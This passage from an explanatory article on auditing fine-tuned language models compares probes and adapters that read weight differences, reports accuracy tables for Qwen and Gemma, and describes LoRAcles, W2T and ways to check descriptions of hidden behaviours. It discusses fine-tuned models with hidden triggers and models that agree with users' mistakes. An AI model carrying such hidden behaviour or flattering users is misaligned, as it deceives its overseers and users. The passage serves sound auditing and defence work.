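| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
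| Most common training label | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

For new models and new categories, the standard adapter was less accurate than a baseline that gave the same answer every time. The delta-aware adapter beat that baseline by 7.9 points in Qwen and 0.9 in Gemma. Accuracy favours a method that always gives the most common label, and both adapters beat the baseline on a measure that weights the three labels equally. But on that measure the standard adapter scored higher than the delta-aware one in Gemma (36.7 versus 26.3). Yoshida and colleagues accept that these classification results show no clear practical advantage over a probe. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a report, and the delta-aware adapter wrote the best reports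 in their tests.

They then swapped activations between pairs of models whose safety had shifted in opposite directions. The answers changed most when they replaced the outputs of the base weights in late MLP layers. Those weights are identical in both models, so their outputs differed only because earlier changes had altered the inputs. In the standard adapter, replacing only the outputs of the fine-tuning weights had a small effect, sometimes in the wrong direction. This fits the view that the standard adapter responds to the consequences of ΔW rather than to ΔW itself.

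### Giving the numbers to another model

Another approach treats the weight difference as data. Many pairs of matrices B and A give the same low-rank update BA, so *W2T* (2026) converts each adapter to a standard decomposition before predicting its attributes and performance.

*LoRAcles* trains language models on up to 100,000 adapters to take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. The paper reports the best results yet on AuditBench and some success at describing triggers that depend on meaning, which earlier tools had not managed. The answers are still unreliable because the models invent changes and describe only the most prominent of the real ones.

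### Checking an answer

A description of this kind is a hypothesis about behaviour, which an auditor can test on the fine-tuned model without the adapter. If the description is that the model now agrees with users' mistakes, the auditor can give the base and fine-tuned models prompts containing mistakes and count how often each one agrees. A hidden topic is harder to confirm, because ordinary prompts won't bring it up and DIT could not recover the trigger code that would. Knowing the topic still helps, since existing programs that search for triggers mostly look for the input that produces a known output.

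Controls can expose answers that come from the adapter itself. An auditor can add the adapter to the base model and to a control model without the hidden behaviour, then ask each the same question. If both name the same topic as the audited model, the answer is weak evidence about the hidden behaviour. Asking one adapter repeatedly is a weaker check, because it may give the same false answer each time. A second adapter trained on a different set of behaviours would be less likely to share the error.
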